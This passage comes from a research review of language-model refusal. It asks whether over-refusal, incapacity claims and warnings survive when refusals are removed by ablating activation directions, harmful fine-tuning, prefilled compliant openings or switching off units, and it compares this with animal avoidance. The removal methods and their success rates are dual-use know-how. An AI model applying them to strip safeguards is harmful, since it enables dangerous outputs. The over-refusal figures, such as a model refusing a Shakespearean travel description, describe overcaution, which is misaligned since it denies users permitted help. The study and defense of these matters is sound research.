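Claims of incapacity might survive because many of them are true. A text model can't transcribe a recording that nobody has attached, even after its refusals are removed. Asking for the rest of an incomplete question is also usually a normal response. The four kinds of request for which noncompliance held up best come from a dataset of requests that a model should not simply carry out, so much of what survived was appropriate behavior. False claims of incapacity would be overcautious, but the ablation experiments did not test for them.

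These replies are also hard to score. Joad and colleagues' automatic classifier matched human annotators on 96.3% of the replies that the annotators agreed on. But the annotators disagreed with one another on about 11% of replies, often because the model had asked for clarification, or had stated a limitation and then helped anyway. Requests with missing information seem especially likely to produce such replies.

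Lee's "learned incapacity" case study is about false claims of incapacity by a chat model that would analyze other companies but not its own provider. The evidence is weak because it comes mainly from one conversation in Korean with an unnamed commercial model. Lee also held the conversation, selected it because it contained this pattern, and classified the replies.

Lee also repeatedly pressed the model to explain its contradictions, and it eventually called its behavior "an obvious inconsistency". This admission is weak evidence, because chat models often give in to persistent users. The tasks also weren't very comparable. The model assessed the prospects of hiring startups in Korea, which it could do from general knowledge. It would not judge whether its provider had trained it to steer users towards a paid product, but that depended on training decisions it may have had no information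 about.

The provider's standing instructions could have produced the same behavior without any learned avoidance. Lee also didn't try to remove the behavior, so the case study provides no evidence about whether false claims of incapacity survive when other refusals are removed.

### Harmless tasks with alarming words

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied over-refusal by giving Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks that involved sensitive text. One task was to classify the sentence "How to kill a person?" as positive, negative or neutral.

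Over-refusal depended on the task as well as on alarming wording, and it varied greatly between tasks. In an extended set of prompts, the model refused 37% of translations, 28% of sentiment judgments and 24% of requests for keywords. It refused less than 2% of requests to label parts of speech or shuffle the words, and none of the requests to decrypt a text, perhaps because encryption hid the alarming words. Some of these rates rest on fewer than 50 prompts, but the range is too wide to be due to chance.

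*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The researchers removed the openly harmful words from harmful requests used in safety training, leaving only the ordinary wording. In the model's activations, harmless requests that it refused were closer to this leftover wording than harmless requests that it answered. This fits Kim and Kim's finding that a model can learn to associate refusal with surface features of a request.

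Maskey and colleagues found that activations in Llama's middle layers grouped mostly by task. Wrongly refused translations lay close to translations the model had carried out, rather than among the harmful requests. The researchers then compared the average direction from answered to wrongly refused harmless requests with the direction for harmful refusals. The two overlapped only partly, with a cosine of 0.41.

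Ablating the harmful-refusal direction reduced refusal of harmful requests from 65% to 20% and over-refusal from 55% to 25%. Maskey and colleagues conclude that this kind of ablation is poorly suited to correcting over-refusal, since it removes more of the refusals a developer wants to keep than of the unwanted ones.

Warranted refusal fell by 45 points and over-refusal by 30, a modest difference that comes from one run on one model. If each rate were based on about 50 prompts, the difference would be about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The evidence that over-refusal fell substantially is therefore stronger than the evidence that it fell less than warranted refusal.

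The geometry also makes over-refusal look more independent than it is. If a direction $v$ has cosine $c$ with the ablated direction $r$, ablation leaves this fraction of its length:

$$\frac{\lVert v - r(r \cdot v) \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert} = \sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

With $c = 0.41$, the fraction is 0.91. Ablation would preserve about nine-tenths of the average difference between wrongly refused and answered requests, yet more than half of the over-refusals disappeared. The small part of this difference that over-refusal shares with harmful refusal seems to cause much of the over-refusal. Much of the rest may reflect other differences between the requests, such as how alarming the text is, without causing the model to refuse.

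### Do the two studies conflict?

According to Joad and colleagues, ablating a safety direction makes over-refusal drop towards zero, but Maskey and colleagues still saw refusals on a quarter of the harmless requests in their experiment. The studies used different prompts, models and scoring methods, any of which might explain the disagreement.

The choice of prompts mostly explains why Gemma rarely over-refused after ablation. Joad and colleagues tested over-refusal on harmless requests that Gemma had already answered, so its rate was zero before ablation. Afterwards it was between 0% and 2% across categories. The experiment shows that ablation created little or no over-refusal, but it could not have detected a reduction. Llama and Qwen refused at most 4% of the same requests after ablation, but the paper gives no earlier rates for them.

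The category that the paper labels over-refusal comes from XSTest, a collection of unsafe requests and harmless lookalikes, but an appendix explains that the refused side of the category consists of the unsafe requests. The category had 128 such requests to draw on, which fits that description, since the paper elsewhere counts only 32 harmless XSTest requests that the model refused. Removing these refusals therefore provides more evidence about warranted refusal, not the missing evidence about overcaution.

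In a separate analysis, Joad and colleagues compared harmless requests that a model refused with harmless requests that it answered. The resulting direction had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the direction for harmful refusals. Both studies therefore find that over-refusal has a partly different direction from harmful refusal, with Joad and colleagues finding a larger difference.

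The model may matter too. When Maskey and colleagues repeated their geometric analysis on the extended prompts, the two directions had a cosine of 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in a small Gemma 3 model. Ablating a shared direction might remove over-refusal more completely in that Gemma model, but they report ablation results only for Llama. Model family alone can't explain the difference, since Joad and colleagues' cosine of 0.10 came from an earlier Gemma.

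How refusals were scored probably matters less. Maskey and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it offered alternatives without doing the task, and a stricter definition might have lowered their 25%. Joad and colleagues did not test whether over-refusal falls, and a different definition of refusal would not change that.

The apparent conflict therefore mostly goes away, and Maskey and colleagues' result is the more relevant one. Other removal experiments are also limited by low starting rates of over-refusal. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that after abliteration, another name for removing refusal by ablation, refusals of harmful requests generally fell while refusals of harmless ones stayed mostly low. In Lee and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, over-refusal fell to zero, but from only 3.5%. None of these results suggests that over-refusal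 is especially hard to remove.

### How often do current models over-refuse?

The answer depends mostly on what people ask. Anthropic's general tests in 2026 found over-refusal rates below 2% for its recent models, but specialist tests have found far more. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein research. The requests came in threes, asking for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a toxin or similarly restricted target.

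In May 2026, the models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The requests were split equally among three levels of risk, so the most cautious model must have refused at least 84% of the harmless requests, even if it refused everything at the two higher levels.

A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model is good at telling risky requests from safe ones. For that, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's $J$, which here amounts to

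$$J = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{restricted target}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless target})$$

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Over-refusal does not always decline from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at spotting the riskier requests.

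*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a sure payoff and a gamble. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that the researchers left it out of their analysis. On one task, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure payoff came first. The slightly older Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused. The order of the options doesn't affect whether the choice is dangerous, so Opus 5.5 must have been reacting to the wording.

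These refusals may not have come from the model itself. A safety filter returned a refusal code without a reason, and the researchers couldn't investigate further. Weidener and colleagues similarly suspect that many refusals by Anthropic's models came from the company's wider system, partly because nearly all had the same stated reason. That uniformity is ambiguous evidence, because ordinary refusal training also produces very similar replies.

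Fine-tuning a model or ablating a direction in its activations doesn't change a separate filter. If a commercial service still refused harmless requests after such an intervention, the filter could be responsible, in which case the refusals wouldn't be evidence of what the model had learned. Researchers mostly ran the removal experiments on open models without filters, so the results are hard to compare with refusal rates from commercial services.

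### Can over-refusal go without warranted refusal?

If over-refusal and warranted refusal are partly separate, developers should be able to reduce one and keep the other. Maskey and colleagues tried a task-dependent intervention, which was more selective than the general ablation. It reduced over-refusal from 55% to zero, but it also reduced refusal of harmful requests from 65% to 30%.

Training has worked better. Kim and Kim reduced over-refusal by changing the form of refusals, with little loss of warranted refusal. But their models learned this form from the start, so the experiment shows more about preventing over-refusal than about removing it.

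In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had seven safety-trained models rewrite sensitive requests to bring out a legitimate need, then revise their original answers to meet that need safely. They trained each model on its own revised answers. A separate judge model preferred the trained Llama-3.1-8B's answers 89.7% of the time and the original model's 9.1% of the time. The two Mistral models did not improve.

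The new answers appear to be as safe as the old ones. The judge nearly always rated the two equally harmless, and a separate classifier rated between 91.5% and 100% of the new answers safe. The helpfulness results are less certain, because the judge agreed with most human raters on only about three-quarters of 50 sampled comparisons.

Revising the answers doesn't quite cure over-refusal, though. Before the final training step, the revised answers beat the originals by 63.4% to 21.4% on explicitly harmful requests, but the two were about even on harmless ones, at 31.9% to 32.0%. The gain came from replacing bare refusals of harmful requests with safe and useful replies. This suggests that a model can stop refusing bluntly without losing the caution behind those refusals.

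### Warnings and recognition

Counting refusals misses a lot of caution. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 replies to harmful requests, from intact and altered models, for both explicit refusal and safety. The two scores disagreed on 9,653 replies. Of these, 92% (nearly a tenth of all replies) contained no standard refusal, but the safety classifier still rated them safe. Some were warnings or lectures, as in the runs where the researchers froze the lower layers, but others may have been useless.

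Current commercial models also hedge. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models often hedged while helping with the riskiest protein requests. These answers would count as compliance in a simple tally. But warnings about restricted toxins may be sensible. To find out whether overcautious warnings survive, researchers would need to count needless warnings on harmless requests before and after removing refusal, which none of these studies did.

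The evidence that recognition survives is much better. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) ablated the refusal direction in three models and then trained new probes to detect moral content in their activations. The probes were perfectly accurate before and after the ablation. A small loss of information might not lower a perfect score, and a new probe can find information that the model no longer uses. Still, the ablation clearly did not erase the information.

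Recognizing harmful requests also involves more than spotting alarming words. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a model on harmful and harmless requests with closely matched wording. A probe that used only surface features scored 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from chance, while a probe of the model's internal activity scored up to 0.99. The model's refusal had not been removed, so this doesn't show that these distinctions survive its removal.

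A model needs recognition to decide when caution is appropriate, so recognition isn't overcaution in itself. Base models already have much of this ability. In the table, "shallow" means removing refusal also removes most of the behavior, and "sticky" means much of the behavior remains.

| Component | Shallow or sticky? | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit safety refusals | Shallow | Fine-tuning and ablation remove most of them in many open models | High |
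| Over-refusal of harmless requests | Mostly shallow, perhaps less so under ablation | Falls from 55% to 25% in Maskey and colleagues' experiment, and from 3.5% to zero after fine-tuning | Low to moderate, because the samples are small or the starting rates low |
| Justified claims of incapacity or missing information | Stickier than safety refusals | Joad and colleagues find 34% to 45% remaining in Gemma | Moderate that more remains, but low that this reflects learned caution |
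| False claims of incapacity | Unknown | Lee's single case study, with no attempt at removal | Very low |
| Warnings and moralizing | Partly sticky on harmful requests, unknown on harmless ones | Safe replies without a standard refusal in Lee and colleagues' experiments | Low |
| Recognition that a request is sensitive | Sticky | Probes still work after fine-tuning and ablation | High that the information remains, but much of it predates refusal training |

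## Does the way refusal was trained decide how easily it is removed?

The comparison with persistent avoidance assumes that the model learned to refuse because it was penalized for complying. If models learn to refuse mostly by imitating examples, the easy removal of refusals is weak evidence about the effects of penalties. Refusals might instead be easy to remove because the examples tend to begin the same way.

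### Refusal before safety training

Models learn to refuse some requests from ordinary text. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to the chat models built on them. They identified refusals by stock phrases near the start of each reply. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were already refusing mainly harmful ones.

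Recent base models may refuse partly because their training data contains ChatGPT's refusals, which now appear on the web and in the synthetic text that developers add. But this can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT's release, refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia 12B, an older and weaker model, refused 13%. When the prompt opened with a description of a helpful, polite assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, though often by claiming not to understand or not to be able to help. Since nobody had penalised Pythia for complying, some claims of incapacity may come from imitating how an assistant talks.

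In the Gemma and Qwen models, ablating the chat model's refusal direction also removed the base model's refusals, which suggests that safety training had strengthened a tendency to refuse that the base model already had. In LLaMA 1, ablation barely changed the base model's refusals. But it easily removed the refusals of Vicuna, the chat model built on LLaMA 1, even though Vicuna had copied them from users' conversations with ChatGPT.

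In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed this up with three other base models, which refused 48% (Llama-3-8B), 35% (Qwen-2.5-7B) and 16% (Mistral-7B) of harmful requests. They searched each model for a small set of units that could produce refusals by itself, and the sets they found contained less than 1% of the units. Switching these units off ended nearly all refusal and raised the rate of harmful answers on another test from 33–48% to about 90%. Switching off random units had a much smaller effect.

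When the researchers kept only the selected units and switched off the rest, the models refused every harmful request. This is limited evidence, because the search had selected units for producing refusals, and a network that answered everything with "I cannot" would also score 100%. Separate searches in the same model found sets that overlapped by only 26%. The switching-off result is better evidence that base models contain some working mechanism for refusal, although no single set of units seems to make up that mechanism.

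Some base models hardly refuse at all, such as the base version of OLMo-2 1B in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*. But Yu and colleagues found that a base model closely related to Llama-3.1-8B refused about half the time, while Lee and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning left Llama-3.1-8B with no explicit refusals. The prompts differed, but the fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to comply more than it did before safety training, rather than simply returning it to its pretrained behavior.

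### Where training penalises compliance

In training on demonstrations, nobody marks a compliant answer as bad. Compliance becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one. Suppose the demonstrated refusal starts with token $r$. If training could adjust each token's score $z$ directly, a step of size $\eta$ would change the scores by

$$\Delta z_r = \eta(1 - p_r), \qquad \Delta z_k = -\eta\, p_k \ \text{ for every other token } k$$

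where $p$ is the model's current probability for each token. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* derives the corresponding push on the model's last layer of activations.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model starts its reply with "Sure" 50% of the time, "I" (as in "I can't") 30% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time. With a step size of 1, training on a demonstration that starts with "I" raises the score for "I" by 0.7 and lowers the scores for "Sure" by 0.5 and "Sorry" by 0.2. The demonstration lowers the score of every other opening, whether it complies or refuses, in proportion to how likely that opening was. This helps explain why models trained on similar refusals end up with one stock opening.

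Training on preference pairs does penalise compliance. Each pair contains a preferred refusal $R$ and a rejected compliant answer $C$. One such method, ORPO, combines imitation with a preference term, as *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) summarises it. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$L = -\log p(R) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(R)}{\text{odds}(C)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1 - p(y)}$$

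Here $p(y)$ is the model's probability for answer $y$, adjusted for length, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term rewards copying the refusal. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, falls when the refusal becomes more likely relative to the compliant answer. The trainer supplies the compliant answer, so training can penalise compliance that the model would never have chosen, whereas an animal is shocked only for what it does.

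Reinforcement learning is the closest of these methods to punishment, because the model complies and then receives a low score. Whether a score is low depends on how the model's other answers score. OpenAI's reward, for example, multiplies helpfulness by safety. The invented scores used earlier were 0 for compliance, 0.1 for a bare refusal and 0.6 for a refusal with a safe alternative. If a model gives these answers 10%, 50% and 40% of the time, its average reward is 0.29. Training that compares each answer with this average would teach the model to avoid compliance, which scores 0.29 below average, and also the bare refusal, which scores 0.19 below.

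It is hard to say how much each method contributes to a finished model's refusals. OLMo-2 1B refused nearly all of 60 harmful requests after training on demonstrations alone, so imitation was enough to produce refusal. Ablation removed substantially less refusal at that point than it did after preference training and the later reinforcement stages. We would expect the opposite if penalties made refusal harder to ablate. But the stages also used different data and training lengths, so the comparison can't show that preference training caused the difference.

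Developers can teach refusal during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections on safety to the pretraining text, which cut a base model's rate of harmful completions from 9.9% to 2.9%, or to 1.0% in another version. The same paper found that SafeLM, a model with refusals in its pretraining data, refused to describe a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style because the style was "not appropriate". Overcaution can apparently develop through imitation too.

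### Varying how refusals begin

The most direct test of whether uniform training examples make refusal easy to remove is Labunets's experiment on OLMo-2 1B. Labunets paired the same 40 harmless chemistry questions with five sets of refusals, which used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening tokens, and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. In the main comparison, Labunets stopped training each copy once it refused at least 60% of the questions, so that the copies started from similar refusal rates.

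Ablating a single direction then removed less refusal from the copies with more varied openings. Labunets also followed two of the copies through training, and the largest drop in the refusal rate at any point was 55 percentage points for the copy with 8 openings and 37.5 points for the copy with 16.

The proposed explanation uses a quantity called stable rank, which measures how many directions a set of numbers effectively spreads over. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the strengths of a matrix $M$ along its main directions, with $\sigma_1$ the largest, then

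$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

For a table that records only which token each refusal starts with, the stable rank is one divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if every refusal starts with "I", 2 if half do, and 16 if 16 openings are equally common. Labunets found that more varied examples also raised the stable rank of the changes training makes to the activations, and of the resulting refusal activations, though by much less. In the ordinary model, the refusal activations had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

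This is good evidence that the wording of the examples affects how narrow refusal becomes. It also shows that the narrowness doesn't require harmful requests, since the chemistry questions were innocuous. The evidence on removal is weaker. Removing one direction should have less effect when refusal occupies several, and the study doesn't establish what happens when someone removes them all. Labunets also calculated each direction from the same requests used to test it, and studied only one small model, which had already had refusal training.

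In the training curves, ablation had the greatest effect when the refusal rate first reached its maximum. Its effect declined with further training, even though a count of refusals would have shown little change over that period. This may matter more for the comparison with animals because it loosely resembles the effect of extra training in rats, although ablation and extinction are different tests.

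### Building in a second way to refuse

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tried to spread refusal across several directions. The title borrows an engineering term for systems that default to the safe state when part of them breaks. Coalson and Hong found a direction that controls refusal, ablated it, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests without it. They then found another direction and trained with both ablated, and so on for ten rounds. To limit side effects, they also trained the model to keep its original predictions on harmless requests.

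In Llama-3-8B, ablating all ten directions afterwards raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. The control condition also went through ten rounds, but the researchers ablated only the latest direction in each round, so the model could keep using the earlier ones. Ablating all ten of the control's directions raised the rate to 97%, even though several of them could still cause refusals when added to the activations. Having many directions that can trigger refusal evidently doesn't protect a model unless it has also learned to refuse using one of them when the others are missing.

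The protection also held when the researchers computed new directions. Across four models, ablating such directions produced harmful answers to 52% to 93% of requests before the training and 0% to 8.5% after it. The average after training was 2.5%, compared with 5.5% to 22.4% for four other ways of strengthening refusal. The method that reached 5.5% trains models to resist disturbances to their input and doesn't deliberately build separate directions, so redundancy may not be the only way to make refusal less fragile. But that method also made models refuse many more harmless requests.

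Coalson and Hong's training also has drawbacks. Four of the five models tested became less likely to answer harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, with compliance falling from 72% to 46% in Llama 2 and from 100% to 76% in the larger Gemma model. Those figures come from only 50 questions, and the training data included 200 others from the same collection, so over-refusal could be worse on questions from other sources. Scores for conversation quality fell by up to half a point out of ten in four models and rose slightly in the fifth. Each training update took about twice as much computation as in ordinary fine-tuning.

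The retrained Llama-3-8B's refusals were still shallow in another sense. When the researchers started its reply with the first words of a compliant answer, it went on to give harmful answers at least 83.5% of the time, compared with at most 5.5% for the two Gemma models and Qwen. A model can therefore have several independent ways to start refusing and still have trouble stopping once it has begun to comply. Both problems are called "shallow" refusal, but training that fixes one may not fix the other.

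Yu and colleagues took almost the opposite approach and confined safety training to the small set of units they had found in the base model. Compared with ordinary safety training, this lowered harmfulness scores by an average of 63% and refusals of harmless requests by 58%. So concentrating refusal and spreading it out can both make a model behave well, and good behavior doesn't show how easily someone could disrupt it. Coalson and Hong found that when refusal was spread out, removing it by switching off units reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks more. In three of four original models, switching off units could produce harmful answers at least 85% of the time while reducing accuracy by less than 8%. After the new training, producing harmful answers at that rate reduced accuracy by about 19%.

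### Reasons, stock phrases and preferences

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching the same base models to refuse: plain demonstrations, demonstrations that reason about the request before deciding, and preference training with ORPO. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers to 420 harmful requests, many of them disguised, and how often it refused 250 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

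| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers | Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal | Gemma-2-9B, harmful answers | Gemma-2-9B, over-refusal | Qwen3-8B, harmful answers | Qwen3-8B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% | 6.0% | 72.1% | 0.4% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Plain demonstrations | 34.3% | 59.6% | 31.0% | 36.0% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Reasoned demonstrations | 6.7% | 42.8% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
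| Preference pairs | 1.2% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Training on plain demonstrations did worst on both counts in every model. It produced more over-refusal than preference training did, although the difference in Gemma was small enough to be chance. Only preference training explicitly penalised compliance, so that penalty does not seem to be what makes refusal spread to harmless requests.

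Preference training also gave the strongest refusal overall. On a separate set of 2,000 adversarial requests, adding reasons to the demonstrations helped only a little, and not at all in Qwen. Preference training cut the rate of harmful answers by about half or more in Llama and Qwen, and from 44.2% to 3.4% in Gemma. But the demonstration runs used 16,000 ordinary requests and 4,000 safety requests, whereas the preference run used 11,179 prompts from the safety collection. The additional safety data might explain some of preference training's advantage.

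The methods also produced different internal patterns. The refusal directions from plain demonstrations and preference pairs were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoned demonstrations. In Llama and Qwen, training on reasoned demonstrations made the refusal signal grow gradually through the layers, while the other methods produced a peak. Refusal that builds gradually might be harder to interrupt, but Nguyen and colleagues tested steering and disguised requests, not removal.

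One of their steering results does bear on how strongly a model refuses. When they steered the preference-trained Gemma a fixed distance away from refusal, over-refusal fell from 31.2% to 20.4%, while harmful answers rose only slightly. Full ablation would not show this difference. The result suggests that over-refusal was the weaker tendency in this model, with harmful requests taking it further past its threshold for refusing than harmless lookalikes did.

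Kim and Kim's experiment, in which dropping the stock apology reduced over-refusal, is a cleaner test of what the refusal's wording contributes. They also trained models on the apology without reasons. Llama then answered 48% and 44% of the two sets of harmless questions, slightly more than after training on both parts and far fewer than after training on reasons alone. On four collections of adversarial requests, the apology alone protected least. Llama gave harmful answers to 25% of these requests after training on apologies alone, 20% after reasons alone and 21% after both. For Mistral, the figures were 27%, 15% and 16%.

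The reasons therefore provided most of the benefit, and adding a stock apology increased over-refusal while adding almost no protection. If a model declines by explaining what is wrong with a request, there is no single stock phrase that fine-tuning can make unlikely. That might make its refusals harder to remove, but a model that resists cleverly worded requests doesn't necessarily resist new training.

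### Can refusal withstand later fine-tuning?

Some defenses act during later fine-tuning. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* describes one called SafeHold, for models that write code. After harmful fine-tuning with SafeHold, five models still had a 34% to 77% probability of opening with a refusal. SafeHold prevented 63% to 83% of the drop in that probability that would otherwise have occurred. The directions that represent harmfulness turned by 20° on average, compared with 54° without the defense.

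A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could use such a method, because the company runs the training, but someone with a copy of the weights can leave it out. Partly preserving the openings of refusals also doesn't guarantee safe replies, since a model may begin by refusing and then comply.

In an adaptive test, which is harder to pass, the tester knows about the defense and changes the attack to suit it. Freezing a model's lower layers, for example, protects refusal only until an attacker adds more harmful examples. Coalson and Hong wrote three of their six attacks specifically against each strengthened model, and harmful answers still averaged only 1.6% across all six. But those attacks changed the request and left the weights alone. When the researchers also controlled the start of the reply, Llama-3-8B lost most of its protection. Success against one kind of adaptive attack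 doesn't show that refusal would survive another, let alone further training.

Varied refusal openings alone may not help much against fine-tuning. The formula for demonstrations also applies when the examples show compliance. Suppose a model refuses 96% of the time and starts its other replies with "Sure". With a step size of 1, a compliant example raises the score for "Sure" by 0.96. If all refusals share one opening, that opening's score falls by 0.96, so the gap between the two scores closes by 1.92. If the model splits its refusals equally among 16 openings, each has a probability of 0.06 and its score falls by 0.06, so the gap closes by 1.02. In this simplified calculation, variety slows the loss of refusal by at most a factor of two. Real training changes weights that all the openings share, which could make the benefit smaller or larger.

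### Is refusal shallow, or were its targets narrow?

Refusal seems to depend on so few directions in activation space largely because of how developers train it. In Labunets's experiment, changing only the wording of the refusals changed how much one ablation could remove. Coalson and Hong took models whose refusals had depended heavily on one direction and gave them refusal that survived the loss of ten. These results show that refusal does not always have to depend on a single direction.

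It is much less clear that fine-tuning removes refusal easily for the same reason. To test this, researchers would need to teach refusal in different ways until the models refused equally often, then give them all the same further training. The comparisons of varied openings, reasons and preferences did not include that second step. Direct training on contrary examples may overwrite almost any such habit, however varied the original training was.

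All these experiments used open models with no more than 14 billion parameters, and the results on varied openings come from a single model with about 1 billion. Coalson and Hong note that models trained to reason before answering may refuse through different mechanisms. Nguyen and colleagues left out on-policy methods, which repeatedly train a model on its own new answers, because including them would have made the comparison less controlled. This omission matters most for the comparison with avoidance, because on-policy training is the kind in which a model can comply and then be penalized for it.

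## Do these findings refute the comparison with avoidance?

The avoidance analogy predicts that a model will keep refusing after the penalty for complying is gone. Most of the experiments that removed refusals trained the model to comply or interfered with its activations, instead of withdrawing a penalty. An animal that had learned to avoid shocks might also stop avoiding them if experimenters treated it similarly.

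### Matching the procedures

In fine-tuning on compliant answers, the trainer, rather than the model, chooses the response. The closest equivalent for a dog in a shuttle box would be to hold it in place when the tone sounds and feed it for staying. The dog would probably jump less afterwards, but we wouldn't learn how long it would have kept jumping if left alone.

Ablation is more like inactivating a brain region. The review *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* (Ball and Gunaydin, 2022) cites a rodent study suggesting that avoidance which outlasts response prevention depends on the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. If so, a response can persist after a treatment designed to end it and still stop when one region is inactivated.

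| Procedure with an animal | Closest procedure with a model | Have researchers tried it on refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the punishment and leave the animal free to avoid (extinction) | Score compliance and refusal alike, and keep training the model on its own answers | Only approximately |
| Stop the punishment and block avoidance (response prevention) | Make the model start complying, score the result neutrally, then let it answer freely | Apparently not |
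| Force the animal to do something else and reward it | Fine-tune on compliant answers | Often |
| Reward something else and let the animal choose | Reward the model when its own answers comply | Yes |
| Inactivate a brain region | Ablate a direction | Often |

Extinction is the hardest of these to match, because withdrawing a penalty can leave a reason to comply. If OpenAI stopped scoring safety in the earlier invented example, a detailed answer to a dangerous request would earn 0.9 and a bare refusal 0.1. The hungry rat is in a similar position when the shock is off but the food is still at the end of the alley. The dog gains only a little saved effort by staying put, so its closest match is an equal reward for compliance and refusal.

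A model may also learn less than an animal does from a missing penalty. In the actor-critic account, an animal that stays put and receives no shock does better than it predicted, and this prediction error drives learning. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, makes no such separate prediction. It samples several answers to one request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers earn the same score, none is above average, so the missing penalty has no effect.

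### Supplied answers and the model's own answers

A simple calculation shows how much the procedure matters. Suppose that a single number $\theta$ controls the probability $p$ that a model complies with a request:

$$p = s(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}$$

Fine-tuning on compliant answers tries to increase $\log p$, whose slope with respect to $\theta$ is $1-p$. On-policy training, on the model's own answers, tries to increase the average reward. If complying earns $d$ more than refusing, the slope of the average reward is $p(1-p)d$. With a learning rate of 1, the two kinds of training therefore move $\theta$ at these speeds:

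$$\text{supplied answers: } \frac{d\theta}{dt} = 1-p \qquad\qquad \text{own answers: } \frac{d\theta}{dt} = p(1-p)\,d$$

The extra factor of $p$ appears because on-policy training can reinforce compliance only when the model complies. Adding up the time needed to get from a starting probability $p_0$ to one half gives

$$T_{\text{supplied}} = \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} + 1 - \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

$$T_{\text{own}} = \frac{1}{d}\left[\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} - \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$$

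| Starting chance of complying | Time with supplied answers | Time with own answers, $d = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.1 | 13.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.9 | 1,013 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 14.8 | about 1,000,000 |

A refusal that is a thousand times more automatic takes about twice as long to undo by fine-tuning on supplied answers, but about a thousand times as long when the model has to learn from its own choices. Fine-tuning is therefore a poor test of how persistent a refusal is, because the time it takes hardly depends on how automatic the refusal is, which is what would make it persist.

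When $d = 0$, the match for the dog's disconnected shock, on-policy training doesn't change $\theta$. The model keeps refusing forever, as we would expect from the avoidance analogy. But this is weak support for the analogy, because every behavior in the calculation persists in the same way. A model rewarded for writing in rhyme would keep rhyming once rhyme and prose earned the same reward, whereas a rat that has pressed a lever for food usually stops when the food stops. The calculation also depends only on the current values of $p$ and $d$, so a refusal learned through penalties behaves exactly like one copied from examples. Penalties could therefore produce an especially persistent kind of refusal only if real models differ from this calculation.

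The formulas partly describe real training. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected push from a request is close to zero whenever its rewards vary little between answers, whether the average reward is high or low. This includes requests the model nearly always refuses. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a more general formula for fine-tuning that covers whole replies and allows training on one request to affect others. With only two possible answers, this formula reduces to the $1-p$ rule apart from a constant.

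Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, ran into the same problem from the other side. They were trying to teach models to be safe, but half of the groups of eight sampled answers were entirely unsafe, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. If $p$ is the chance that any one answer complies, a group of $G$ answers contains both kinds with probability

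$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $G = 8$ this is 0.8%, and it is also 0.8% for a model that complies 99.9% of the time. Habitual compliance therefore gets stuck under on-policy training in the same way as habitual refusal, so getting stuck is not specific to avoidance.

### Where the calculation is too simple

Microsoft (2026) used GRPO to reward 15 open models for complying with a single, fairly mild request. The training reliably weakened the safety behavior of all 15, including on unrelated kinds of harm. This contradicts the expectation, based on the figures above, that a model that almost always refuses should respond very slowly to rewards for complying.

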